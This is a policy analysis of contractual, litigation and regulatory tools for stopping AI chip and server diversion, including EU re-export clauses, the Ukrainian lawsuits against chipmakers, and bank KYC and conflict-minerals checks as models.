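Arrow, a large electronics distributor, has resellers complete its *Reseller End Use and Export Compliance Certification (EUC) Instructions* (2023). The certificate identifies no particular end user and covers everything the reseller buys for three years unless the reseller's circumstances change. A company could therefore sign it when buying memory chips and order something far more sensitive two years later under the same certificate. Most of the promises are also made "to its knowledge", so a reseller can sign truthfully without asking where the goods are going, and may learn something that prevents it from signing if it does ask.

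The *Appendix Export Control and Sanctions Compliance* from the Taiwanese server maker ASUS requires the buyer to certify that no company on the Entity List or certain other lists owns half or more of it, and to tell ASUS if any statement turns out to be untrue. ASUS can end the contract at once if the buyer has lied. However, the certificate excludes the export classifications for advanced AI chips and for computers containing them, so ASUS presumably handles those sales separately.

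The *Export Compliance Policy* of Uvation, which sells GPU servers, is better adapted to the chip rules. Customers acknowledge that selling a server to another company in the same country counts as a transfer, which a promise not to "export" might not cover. They also promise not to supply companies that have a Chinese parent but are located in countries not on the restricted list. However, the list follows the November 2023 rules, so it leaves out Malaysia and the four other countries where BIS has since introduced a licence requirement. Sellers have to update their forms whenever BIS changes the rules so that customers' promises still match the law.

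Ingram Micro's *Trade Compliance Information Sheet* (2021), a form for buyers in Qatar, requires them to report any change in who owns or controls their business. This term is useful for AI chips because a sale to the same address may need a licence once a Chinese company has bought the customer.

### One promise, five companies

Suppose Nvidia sells a baseboard to Dell, which builds it into a server and sells that to a distributor in India. The distributor sells the server to a cloud company in Mumbai, which rents it to a tenant. Nvidia wants all of them to promise not to send the server to China without a licence.

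Nvidia can get that promise from Dell, but once Dell sells the server to the distributor, Nvidia has no sales contract with the company that holds its hardware. Dell is in the same position once the distributor sells the server to the cloud company. If the cloud company then ships the server to Shenzhen, it has broken no promise to Nvidia or Dell, although it may well have broken the law.

Sellers can fix much of this by requiring buyers to pass the terms on to their own customers. Dell's terms for India require the distributor to include the export promise in its contract with the end user, who must also agree that Dell can enforce it. Dell could then sue the cloud company despite never having sold it anything. Nvidia could get the same right by requiring Dell to include it, but whether Nvidia has done so isn't public.

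Distributors pass manufacturers' terms on to their customers. Customers of TD SYNNEX, another large distributor, accept such terms by buying the product. The reseller boxxe's *Dell Trade Compliance Terms* require its customers to screen the end users of Dell products against US lists of restricted parties. But if one distributor leaves the clause out, nobody further down the chain has agreed to it, and Dell can act only against the distributor.

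Cloud companies, which buy many AI servers, may also fall outside these arrangements. Dell's reseller terms for China and the United Kingdom normally exclude purchases for cloud providers, which presumably sign a different contract.

Cloud tenants never hold the server, so a promise from them about where it goes means little. The cloud company needs tenants to disclose their owners and agree not to let anyone else use the computing power. Nvidia's software licences provide a model for this. Nvidia (2025) requires customers to have enforceable agreements with their own users that protect Nvidia at least as well as the licence does. Nvidia (2026) requires customers to help investigate users who break the terms. Under a separate agreement for Nvidia's AI software, customers must report suspected misuse to the company.

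These licences cover software, but they give Nvidia a direct contract with companies that bought their hardware from someone else. Nvidia could make accurate reporting of a server's location a condition of the licence. A smuggler might ignore the condition and keep running the software, but an honest cloud company would have good reason to comply.

The data centre's owner may also have a contract with whoever holds the hardware. A legal advisory published by National Law Review suggests that data-centre operators should know which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and why. An operator that only rents out space and power could require its customer to give notice before removing any servers, and would probably see them being removed.

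These contract terms don't bind a company in Shenzhen that receives a smuggled server, because it has no contract with anyone in the chain except the smuggler. The seller normally can't demand the server back either. Supermicro, for example, gives up ownership when it makes the goods available to a carrier at its own facility. After that, it has a claim on them only as security for the unpaid price, so it has no claim once the smuggler has paid in full. If the seller leased the server instead, it would remain the owner and could claim it back, though getting it out of China would be harder.

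### The EU's compulsory Russia clause

Article 12g of EU Regulation 833/2014, as explained in the European Commission's *"No Re-export to Russia" Clause* (2024), requires exporters to include a contract clause barring certain buyers outside the EU from re-exporting the goods to Russia. The rule covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", which include electronics that Russia needs for weapons. New contracts have needed the clause since March 2024, and older ones since January 2025. Sales to the United States, Japan and nine other partner countries are exempt.

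The Commission's model clause requires the buyer to use its "best efforts" to stop later resellers from supplying Russia, set up a system to monitor them, and answer the exporter's questions within two weeks. If the buyer breaks these promises, the exporter can end the contract and charge a percentage penalty, which the Commission leaves blank. Exporters can use other wording, but the remedies must be strong enough to deter a breach.

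The EU goes further than US law in two ways. An exporter should refuse to sell to a buyer that will not accept the clause, so the buyer can't avoid it by switching to another EU seller. An exporter must also tell its national authority as soon as it learns of a breach, whereas US law generally lets a company decide whether to report a customer's violation.

ASUS's version of the clause sets a penalty of up to 10 percent of the value of the contract or the goods, whichever is higher, and also lets ASUS recover its losses. If a seller used the same penalty against diversion to China, it would come to at most $50,000 on an order for one $500,000 server, while a smuggler could make about $500,000 by reselling the server there at the grey-market price. Such a penalty would hardly deter anyone, even if the seller were certain to discover the breach and collect the money.

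A penalty clause can also fail in court. The advisory firm Baker Tilly warned companies not to copy the Commission's model clause into contracts under German law, because the clause leaves unclear the amount of the penalty and how it relates to other claims for damages. A German court might therefore strike out the whole clause. The contract would then contain no ban on re-export, and the exporter could be in breach of Article 12g.

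There is little evidence that the clause works. The Commission states that it deters foreign companies from redirecting goods to Russia but gives no figures, and there seem to be no public examples of an exporter collecting the penalty. A similar US rule for AI chips would probably help most by making every seller ask for the same promises, so that careful sellers no longer lose customers to careless ones.

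### How far a seller may restrict resale

Competition law limits how far a seller can restrict resale by its distributors. Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale (United Kingdom)* (2024) normally bars distributors from selling outside their territory, but those based in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, may sell to end users anywhere in that area if they follow the export rules. Dell can forbid a distributor in Paris to supply a company in Shenzhen, but it would find it much harder to stop a sale to a company in Warsaw, because EU competition law strongly protects trade between member states.

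Nvidia probably has to be even more careful because of its large market share. A competition authority might suspect that a total ban on resale was meant to suppress the second-hand market and keep the price of new chips high. A ban that covers only resale without a required licence is much easier to defend, because the law already forbids such sales.

In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, even if the contract restricts resale. Nvidia could sue its own customer for breaking a resale ban, but it could not use its patents to stop the next owner from using the chip.

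Requiring buyers to give notice before reselling would be less restrictive than banning resale. An honest cloud company could still sell its old GPUs, and the original seller could screen the new owner.

### Whether anyone has enforced these terms

No seller appears to have sued an AI hardware buyer for breaking its export promises. In the known cases, sellers inspected buyers or refused to supply them. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed after Megaspeed refused access to its sites, and Supermicro audited Company-1, the customer at the centre of the US indictment. It isn't public whether either seller had a contractual right to inspect, and Supermicro's standard terms don't include one.

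Sellers have reasons to avoid court. A shell company may have no money left by the time the seller finds out about the breach. A lawsuit could also expose the seller's own emails and any warning signs its staff ignored.

The seller may have little to claim, because the smuggler paid for the goods. The seller's main loss would be a fine from BIS. Supermicro's terms limit each side's liability to the price, so on a $500,000 server it could recover at most $500,000 from the buyer, while the maximum civil penalty would be $1 million. A fixed contractual penalty like the EU's would spare the seller from proving its loss, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one far out of proportion to the likely harm.

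Stopping supply is therefore the most practical remedy, because the seller can do it without going to court. Seagate, which paid $300 million over its sales to Huawei, can suspend business immediately with a customer that breaks its export certification. This threat matters to a real cloud company that needs more GPUs next year, but it has little effect on a front company that plans to order once and disappear.

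### What a signed form is worth

Signed assurances from buyers can be useful even though a dishonest buyer will sign almost anything and several of the AI chip prosecutions involve false papers. A false signed statement helps prosecutors show that the buyer meant to deceive, supports the seller's claim that it did not know about the diversion, and can give the seller grounds to cancel the remaining deliveries. If a buyer refuses to name an installation site, the seller has a reason to turn it away before anything ships.

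A contract can't remove the seller's own legal duties, however. Under the *Giga-byte Group Export Control Policy*, customers of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, accept "sole responsibility" for obtaining export licences. That may help Gigabyte recover its costs from a customer, but it would not by itself stop BIS from penalising Gigabyte for exporting a shipment without a licence.

A signed certificate doesn't resolve a red flag either, because once a seller has reason to doubt a buyer, another statement from that buyer adds very little. Harbourline Compute, the invented company in Manila, could sign a perfect end-user certificate, and its data centre would still have enough power for only 117 of the 200 servers it ordered. A certificate can even make the seller's position worse. If the buyer certifies that the servers will stay in Manila and a sales manager has an email about installing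 them in Shenzhen, investigators will ask why the seller believed the certificate.

BIS tells exporters to check completed forms for errors and inconsistencies, so the most useful certificates contain facts the seller can verify, such as the installation address and the name of the data-centre operator.

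## Lawsuits over Western chips in Russian weapons

A sales contract gives no rights to outsiders hurt by diverted goods, so they would have to sue the seller for negligence. Ukrainian civilians have tried this in Texas against companies whose chips were found in Russian missiles and drones. A federal judge dismissed their claims in July 2026 but rejected one of the industry's main defences, which sellers of AI hardware might otherwise have relied on.

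### What investigators find in the wreckage

Most foreign parts in Russian weapons come from American companies. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, documented 450 foreign components and identified 318 as American. By February 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 and identified 2,007 (72 percent) as American. Both counts appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

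Western parts continue to reach Russia's weapons makers. In September 2026 Ukrainian intelligence named 35 companies, including AMD and Micron, whose components it said were in Russia's upgraded Iskander-1000 missile, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms*.

A chip found in the wreckage shows who made it but not how it reached Russia, though its manufacturing date can help narrow that down. Russia could buy many such parts legally before the United States tightened its controls in 2022, so a chip made in 2019 may have arrived through an ordinary sale. That is much less likely for a chip made after the controls were tightened. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a drone brought down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. The outlet is little known, but if the report is right, those chips reached the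 battlefield about eight months after they were made.

### The Senate inquiry into four chipmakers

In September 2023 the Senate subcommittee began examining how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments tried to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. It chose these companies because their products kept appearing in those weapons. Over the following year its staff reviewed thousands of pages of company and BIS records, and export figures for Russia and ten other places, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.

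The staff concluded that the industry's efforts had been "abjectly lacking". They found that none of the four companies audited all its distributors' export controls every year or adequately audited its own. All four had identified and blocked some suspicious sales since the start of 2024, but the staff thought better checks would have caught these sooner. The companies' 2023 exports to several countries linked to diversion were also well above pre-war levels, though this is weaker evidence because some of those countries have large electronics industries.

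The finding on tracing is probably the most damaging. Researchers who recover a chip can send its markings to the maker and ask who bought it, and that buyer can then identify the next one. According to the staff, every company except AMD failed to answer such requests in good time. A chipmaker should be able to look up its own customer, even if it cannot follow a part through five resellers.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who led the inquiry, questioned the companies at a hearing on 10 September 2024. He accused manufacturers of "objectively and consciously failing" to stop Russia from benefiting from their technology, according to Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024). Texas Instruments told the senators that it opposed the use of its chips in Russian weapons and that any shipments to Russia were illicit and unauthorised. Intel has since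 said that it promptly suspended shipments to Russia and Belarus after the invasion and that it holds its distributors to the same legal standards it must meet.

These answers deal with direct sales, which were not the main problem. The staff were asking about chips that distributors had resold through other countries. A company can't really hold distributors to a standard if it seldom checks whether they meet it.

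The staff made nonbinding recommendations for yearly audits of every distributor, prompt answers to tracing requests, and regular submission of compliance plans to BIS for comment. In a second report that December, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the government's own role in the failure of the controls.

### The Texas lawsuits

On 10 December 2025, lawyers for dozens of Ukrainian victims and relatives filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Mouser Electronics, a Texas distributor owned by Berkshire Hathaway. Analog Devices was not a defendant. The suits concern five attacks between 2023 and 2025, one with Iranian-made drones and four with Russian missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *Willful Ignorance*. The targets included playgrounds, a school dormitory and Kyiv's largest children's hospital.

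The plaintiffs argue that the companies sold to third parties that they "knew or should have known" were supplying Russia, and that careless export controls and distributor screening let this continue. They don't accuse the companies of selling to the Russian military itself. As evidence that the companies knew, the plaintiffs cite warnings from government agencies, examinations of recovered weapons and press reports, according to *Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2025). They also argue that Texas law forbids a company to entrust dangerous goods to a known violent actor. That argument would fit a direct sale to Russia much better than a sale to a distributor in Taiwan.

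The companies had the cases moved to federal court, where they became a single case before Judge Sidney Fitzwater. The plaintiffs asked to return to state court but dropped the request in February 2026. Curriden (2026), in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*, reports that their lead lawyer, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that the companies' practices broke export law. Watts would not describe the evidence. If it exists, it would help to show carelessness, but it would not show that a particular chip reached a particular missile.

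The companies then asked the judge to dismiss the case. Their motion and the plaintiffs' reply, summarised by Curriden (2026), in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*, covered five points:

- Federal law: the companies argued that export controls belong to the federal government and leave no room for claims under Texas law. The plaintiffs replied that the export control statute itself preserves other legal remedies.
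- No right to sue: the companies said that private citizens cannot sue over export violations. The plaintiffs said they were suing over ordinary negligence.
- Crimes by others: the companies said that Texas law does not normally make a business responsible for protecting people from third parties' crimes. The plaintiffs said that the harm was foreseeable.
- Causation: the companies said that the plaintiffs had not shown which chips were in which weapons, or that any export violation had put them there. The complaints alleged that the wreckage contained the defendants' parts.
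- Time limits: the companies said that the two-year deadline had passed. The plaintiffs said that they could not have learned of the companies' conduct before September 2024, when the Senate staff published their findings.

At a hearing on 19 May 2026, the judge asked how anyone would know what "ordinary care" required of a chipmaker. A lawyer for the plaintiffs answered, "Expert testimony and common sense," according to *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026). That answer is too vague to help a compliance officer much in deciding how many distributors to audit this year and how thoroughly.

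The same lawyer also argued that Texans owed Ukraine protection because Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons under a 1994 agreement. This was a poor argument, because the United States gave Ukraine security assurances in that agreement, but the agreement did not impose a duty of care on Texas Instruments.

### What the judge decided

Fitzwater ruled on 1 July 2026 that federal law did not block the claims. He dismissed them anyway because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct caused their injuries (Curriden, *Judge*, 2026). The plaintiffs needed to show that the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm and that the harm would not have happened without it. He did not find that the companies had been careful.

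The first part of the ruling matters more for AI hardware. If other courts agree, a server maker could not defeat a negligence suit just by pointing out that BIS regulates exports. The Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor* supports the same conclusion. By six votes to three, the Court allowed a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan to proceed with state-law claims against a military contractor. Morrison Foerster (2026) summarises the rule as allowing such claims where the federal government neither required nor authorised the conduct. The government does not require companies to screen distributors poorly, but it does authorise licensed sales, so Nvidia would have a much better defence if it were sued over an H200 it had shipped to Shanghai under a BIS licence.

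### Why causation is so hard to prove

Suppose a Texas company makes a chip and sells it to a distributor in Taiwan. The distributor sells it to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells it to a firm in Kyrgyzstan, which sends it to a Russian missile factory. A victim of the missile would have to establish at least four things:

1. The missile contained that company's chip.
2. The chip reached Russia through a sale that the company handled carelessly.
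3. Reasonable checks would have stopped it.
4. Russia could not simply have fitted another chip and fired the missile anyway.

Each of the four links in the chain may be likely even if the whole chain is not. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent. Courts don't multiply probabilities like this, but a civil plaintiff generally has to show that the claim as a whole is more likely true than not.

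The Senate staff found that Russia had few ready substitutes for American chips, which helps the plaintiffs somewhat with the last step. The second step is the hardest. The companies' own records would show which distributor received a given batch, but plaintiffs normally get such records only after their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, and the victims needed that evidence to survive the motion. Prompt answers to tracing requests would have supplied some of this evidence, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to answer them.

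Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule for victims who cannot tell whose product hurt them. In 1980 California's highest court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt this approach in an asbestos case in 1989. It would also fit missile parts badly, because the drug makers had sold much the same product, while a missile contains dozens of different chips from different companies.

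Foreseeability is much easier to prove. After years of published reports, no large chipmaker could plausibly deny knowing that some of its chips were reaching Russia. But a chipmaker can know that some chips will be diverted without knowing which distributor is diverting them.

### When a seller assists someone else's crime

Victims can also try to show that a seller aided and abetted the wrongdoer. Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions have made such claims much harder to win.

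In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American terrorism statute. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court held that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack, and that they had not, because they had treated Islamic State much like any other user.

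In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels by failing to control dealers they knew were supplying traffickers. The facts resemble AI chip diversion quite closely, since the gun makers sold to wholesalers, which sold to dealers, some of which sold to smugglers. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers had assisted. It treated their failure to supervise dealers as indifference rather than assistance.

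Nvidia and the server makers could rely heavily on this reasoning. A company that knows some of its servers will end up in China and chooses not to audit its distributors has probably not aided any particular smuggler.

Stronger cases could still succeed under these decisions. In *Taamneh* the Court cited a 1943 case in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The size and persistence of the orders helped show that the company had joined in his crime. A server maker would be in a similar position if it kept filling huge orders for a buyer with no data centre after learning that earlier shipments had gone to Shenzhen. The sales manager in the Osaka example who deleted the email about an installation in Shenzhen might be too.

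Neither decision directly governs the Texas suits, which rest on negligence. Mexico had little choice but to allege aiding and abetting, because Congress has barred most negligence suits against gun makers. Chipmakers have no such protection. The Ukrainian plaintiffs also had a reason to avoid the terrorism statute, which does not cover injuries from armed conflict between nations.

Someone who sues for aiding and abetting has to prove what the seller knew, so a seller that asks few questions is relatively safe. Under negligence law, a seller can be liable for what it should have found out, so negligence claims give companies more reason to investigate their buyers.

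### From missile parts to AI servers

Texas Instruments makes tens of billions of chips a year. Many cost a few dollars or less and can be used in anything from a washing machine to a missile. Investigating each buyer would cost more than most sales are worth, but an eight-GPU server is expensive enough to justify a closer look. The server can also be identified by its serial numbers and built-in keys. A court could therefore often establish who made a diverted server and who first bought it, which the Ukrainians struggled to do for parts in a missile.

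A court would also find it easier to define ordinary care. BIS's guidance for sellers of AI chips is mostly optional, but a judge or jury could use it as evidence of what a careful seller does. In the invented Manila order, for example, an expert witness could point out that the buyer's site was short of power.

Finding someone with a right to sue over a smuggled AI server is difficult. A missile that hits a playground leaves injured people and grieving parents. A server smuggled to Shenzhen may strengthen the Chinese military or help a Chinese company compete with an American one, but this harm is spread across whole countries. If the server helped to train a targeting system that later guided a weapon, a victim would have to prove both links, probably after the server had been scrapped.

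The 1,111 Dell AI servers that an Indian drug company reportedly sent to Russia come closest to supporting a similar lawsuit over AI chips, because they were traceable and Russia was at war. But a Ukrainian plaintiff would still have to show that one of those servers contributed to a particular attack and that Dell should have prevented the sale.

In August 2026 Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families sued Ubiquiti, a New York networking company, in federal court in Manhattan. They say its long-range wireless links were a key part of the communications behind Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* suggests that more suits over technology used in the war may follow. A branded radio link that soldiers use as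 sold is easier to identify than a chip inside a missile, but the plaintiffs may still find it hard to connect a particular link to a particular drone.

### Suits by shareholders

Shareholders can sue over money they lost or over damage to the company they own, without having to trace a server to an injury.

The class action against Supermicro, its chief executive and its finance chief is a securities fraud suit, so the shareholders must show that the company made a materially false statement, knowingly or with serious recklessness, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They will probably have the most difficulty showing what the two men knew. Supermicro's internal investigation found that no current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme, but a court would not have to accept that finding.

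Investors brought a suit of this kind against Nvidia, alleging that it had concealed how much of its gaming revenue came from cryptocurrency miners. An appeals court let the case proceed, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal without deciding it. Investors could try a similar argument about Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. They would have to overcome the defense that he believed it, and show that the statement affected the share price. Smuggled chips were probably worth at most a few percent of Nvidia's revenue, so showing an effect on the share price could be as hard as overcoming that defense.

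Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. Any damages go to the company, and the shareholders must usually show first that its board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Nvidia and Supermicro are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set the standard in the *Caremark* case of 1996 and later decisions. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough, and the judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

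Such claims occasionally succeed. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over aircraft safety in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Export compliance is arguably as central to Nvidia as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Nvidia created a board committee for export compliance only in November 2026, but its audit committee may already have been receiving reports on it. Shareholders with a credible suspicion of wrongdoing can ask to see board minutes and the papers that directors received, a right that the Ukrainian victims lacked. Shareholders could therefore find out what the audit committee knew about diversion. Warren asked Nvidia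 much the same question in June 2026.

Supermicro's directors could cite a compliance team that held shipments and ordered audits, so shareholders would find it difficult to argue that the directors had no compliance system. Shareholders would have to show that the directors consciously ignored warnings about Company-1. A claim against Liaw would be simpler, because a director who knowingly leads a company to break the law is disloyal to it whether or not he supervised anyone. Liaw denies the criminal charges.

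Oversight suits would probably encourage boards to create committees and keep minutes. This is useful if directors then ask about particular customers, but less so if they only approve a quarterly report written to look good in court.

### Whether the threat of lawsuits would help

The best argument for letting victims sue is that officials miss many violations and don't always punish severely the ones they find. Since January 2025, Commerce has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News, or less than $1 million each on average. The Ukrainian plaintiffs are seeking hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a 1 percent chance of losing a $300 million case has an expected cost of $3 million, enough to pay for 300 site visits at $10,000 each. Victims' lawyers can also pursue cases that BIS lacks the staff to investigate.

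The calculation works only if site visits reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit. A court might treat a thorough inspection report as proof that the seller was careful, or treat one doubtful sentence in it as proof that the seller knew about the diversion. A company that fears the second outcome may inspect less or ask its staff not to record their findings. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting sellers that complete a defined set of checks and report what they find.

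The companies' strongest objection is that a jury is poorly suited to decide how much supervision export policy requires. One jury might expect yearly audits of every distributor, while another might think a screening search was enough. The companies would learn the standard years after the sale. This problem is serious for cheap components but smaller for AI servers, because BIS has already described most of the checks.

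Even without any liability, congressional scrutiny may have had some effect on the chipmakers. All four blocked suspicious sales after the start of 2024, a few months into the Senate inquiry. They may have been planning to do so anyway, and the inquiry's staff still found their checks inadequate that September.

For AI servers, lawsuits by victims would probably add little to the powers of BIS, which can already seek large penalties without showing that anyone was hurt. When a customer diverts the servers, however, BIS generally has to show that the seller had knowledge, whereas a negligence plaintiff would need to show only that a careful seller would have found out. BIS could remove that difference by reviving the "reasonable person" standard it proposed in 2004. Careless sellers would then face penalties even when no victim could prove which server had caused the harm.

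## Bank and mineral-sourcing checks as models for vetting chip buyers

US law already requires banks and many manufacturers to investigate the companies they deal with. Banks must know who their customers are, to make money laundering harder. The manufacturers must ask where certain metals in their products come from, because armed groups in central Africa profit from the mines. Researchers have proposed copying parts of the bank rules for AI hardware. Both systems are old enough to show roughly what such checks cost and how often they fail.

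### What a bank must find out and report

The bank rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists a bank's main duties. The case of Hao Global, the Houston shell company that bought baseboards from Lenovo for a buyer in Shenzhen, illustrates how these duties work.

When such a company opens an account, the bank has to confirm that it exists and identify its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. These generally include anyone with at least 25 percent of the shares and someone who runs the company. The bank also has to assess how risky each customer is and check the riskier ones more closely.

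The bank then has to monitor the account for as long as it stays open. Hao Global's bank could see the $1.5 million that arrived from Hong Kong just before the company paid its deposit, and it had good reason to ask what the money was for. Lenovo probably couldn't see that transfer.

If a payment still looks suspicious, the bank must file a suspicious-activity report, usually within 30 days, with FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crime unit. The public can't find out whether Hao Global's bank did so, because banks may not reveal that they have filed a report. The law also protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report, and gives similar protection to banks that register with FinCEN and share their suspicions with one another.

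Regulators confirmed in September 2026 that a bank that has reported a customer may still ask them about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### Inspections and fines

Government examiners regularly inspect banks, and regulators can fine a bank for inadequate checks even without proving that a particular payment was criminal. Under export law, a server maker with a poor compliance programme usually breaks no rule until an unlawful export takes place.

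Banks largely ignored the reporting rules until regulators enforced them. Egan and Heim describe low compliance from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split larger sums into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Smugglers who spread a large server order among several distributors do much the same thing.

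The largest recent case involved TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. That included a $1.43 billion criminal penalty and a $1.3 billion civil penalty from FinCEN, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, the bank failed to monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts after deciding to close them. FinCEN described an employee who took bribes and opened accounts for shell companies.

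Some of these failures resemble those in the AI chip cases. A bank that decides to close an account but keeps processing its payments is like a chipmaker that blocks a customer without telling the server makers who supply that customer. The case of the bribed employee shows that dishonest insiders remain a problem even under bank-style rules.

Fines don't always work the first time. FinCEN penalised TD Bank in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity. When it penalised the bank again in 2024, it also required the bank to accept a four-year monitor and file the reports it had missed (U.S. Treasury, 2024). JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* quotes FinCEN's finding that the bank knowingly spent about a tenth as much on these checks as its peers. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied the remaining allegations.

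### What the bank rules cost and achieve

Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim take these figures from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has some interest in high estimates. By comparison, the 2024 federal budget allotted FinCEN $229 million, about as much as BIS had before its proposed expansion.

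The rules also produce a lot of paperwork. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among the institutions that tracked follow-up, investigators pursued a median of 4 percent of reports.

Banks use such figures to argue for lighter rules, but a report can be useful even if no investigator calls the bank about it, because FinCEN can combine it with others to find patterns that no single bank could see in full. FinCEN used 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity linked to digital-asset investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster.

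Authorities recover only a small share of criminal money, according to several estimates. EU countries seized about €8.2 billion across 2020 and 2021, according to OCCRP's *Europol*. Nine criminal markets in the EU brought in an estimated €92 billion to €188 billion a year, of which authorities seized between 2.2 and 4.4 percent, according to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*. *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023) puts the share below 2 percent. AML Intelligence's *Interpol and FATF agree strategy to improve paltry 1pc of dirty money* cites a UN estimate of less than 1 percent worldwide.

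Nobody has reliable figures for criminal income, and these estimates measure only what police recover. They leave out the crime that banks deter, such as when a drug dealer can't open an account. Judging chip sellers' checks by the number of chips seized would have the same problem, because it would miss the orders that sellers refused. Still, the estimates suggest that criminals keep nearly all their income despite very expensive checks.

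Honest customers also suffer when banks decide that whole groups are too risky. GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated from a survey in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks along the south-west border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may have been criminals, but banks often find it cheaper to close an account than to investigate it. Nvidia's removal of more than half its approved buyers in Asia raises the same concern that honest buyers were cut off.

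### How the bank rules changed in 2026

US regulators have proposed relaxing parts of the system. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that regulators could take certain actions against a bank with a properly established programme only over its most serious failures. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar approach in July.

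In August FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the government, though banks must still identify their customers' owners (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). The exemption makes it harder to expose a front company in Houston, because BIS can't look up the owner in a federal register if the company never had to report one.

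In November FinCEN proposed specifying what banks must learn about each of a customer's owners, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). It would also make permanent an exemption from rechecking the owners each time a customer opens another account. The exemption may be sensible for banks, but it would be a poor rule for AI chips, because a change of owner can mean that the next sale needs a licence.

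### Tracing minerals through smelters

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. Under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), certain companies that need these minerals for their products must make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking their suppliers. If the minerals might have come from the region and might not be scrap, the company must investigate their source and the route they took.

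Conflict-minerals law does not punish a company for buying minerals that financed an armed group. It only requires the company to report the purchase, as Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Export law, by contrast, forbids a sale that the seller knows will end in diversion.

Companies that investigate generally follow guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It has five steps:

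1. Set up a policy and a system for managing suppliers.
2. Identify risks in the supply chain.
3. Respond to those risks, if necessary by dropping a supplier.
4. Have independent auditors check key points in the chain.
5. Report publicly every year.

The audits concentrate on smelters and refiners, which GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes as "choke points". Thousands of mines supply far fewer smelters, whose metal goes into many products, so a phone maker can rely on one audit of a smelter instead of sending people to every mine. But GAO warned in 2016 that Congress lacked information on the accuracy of the audits and other checks behind companies' filings.

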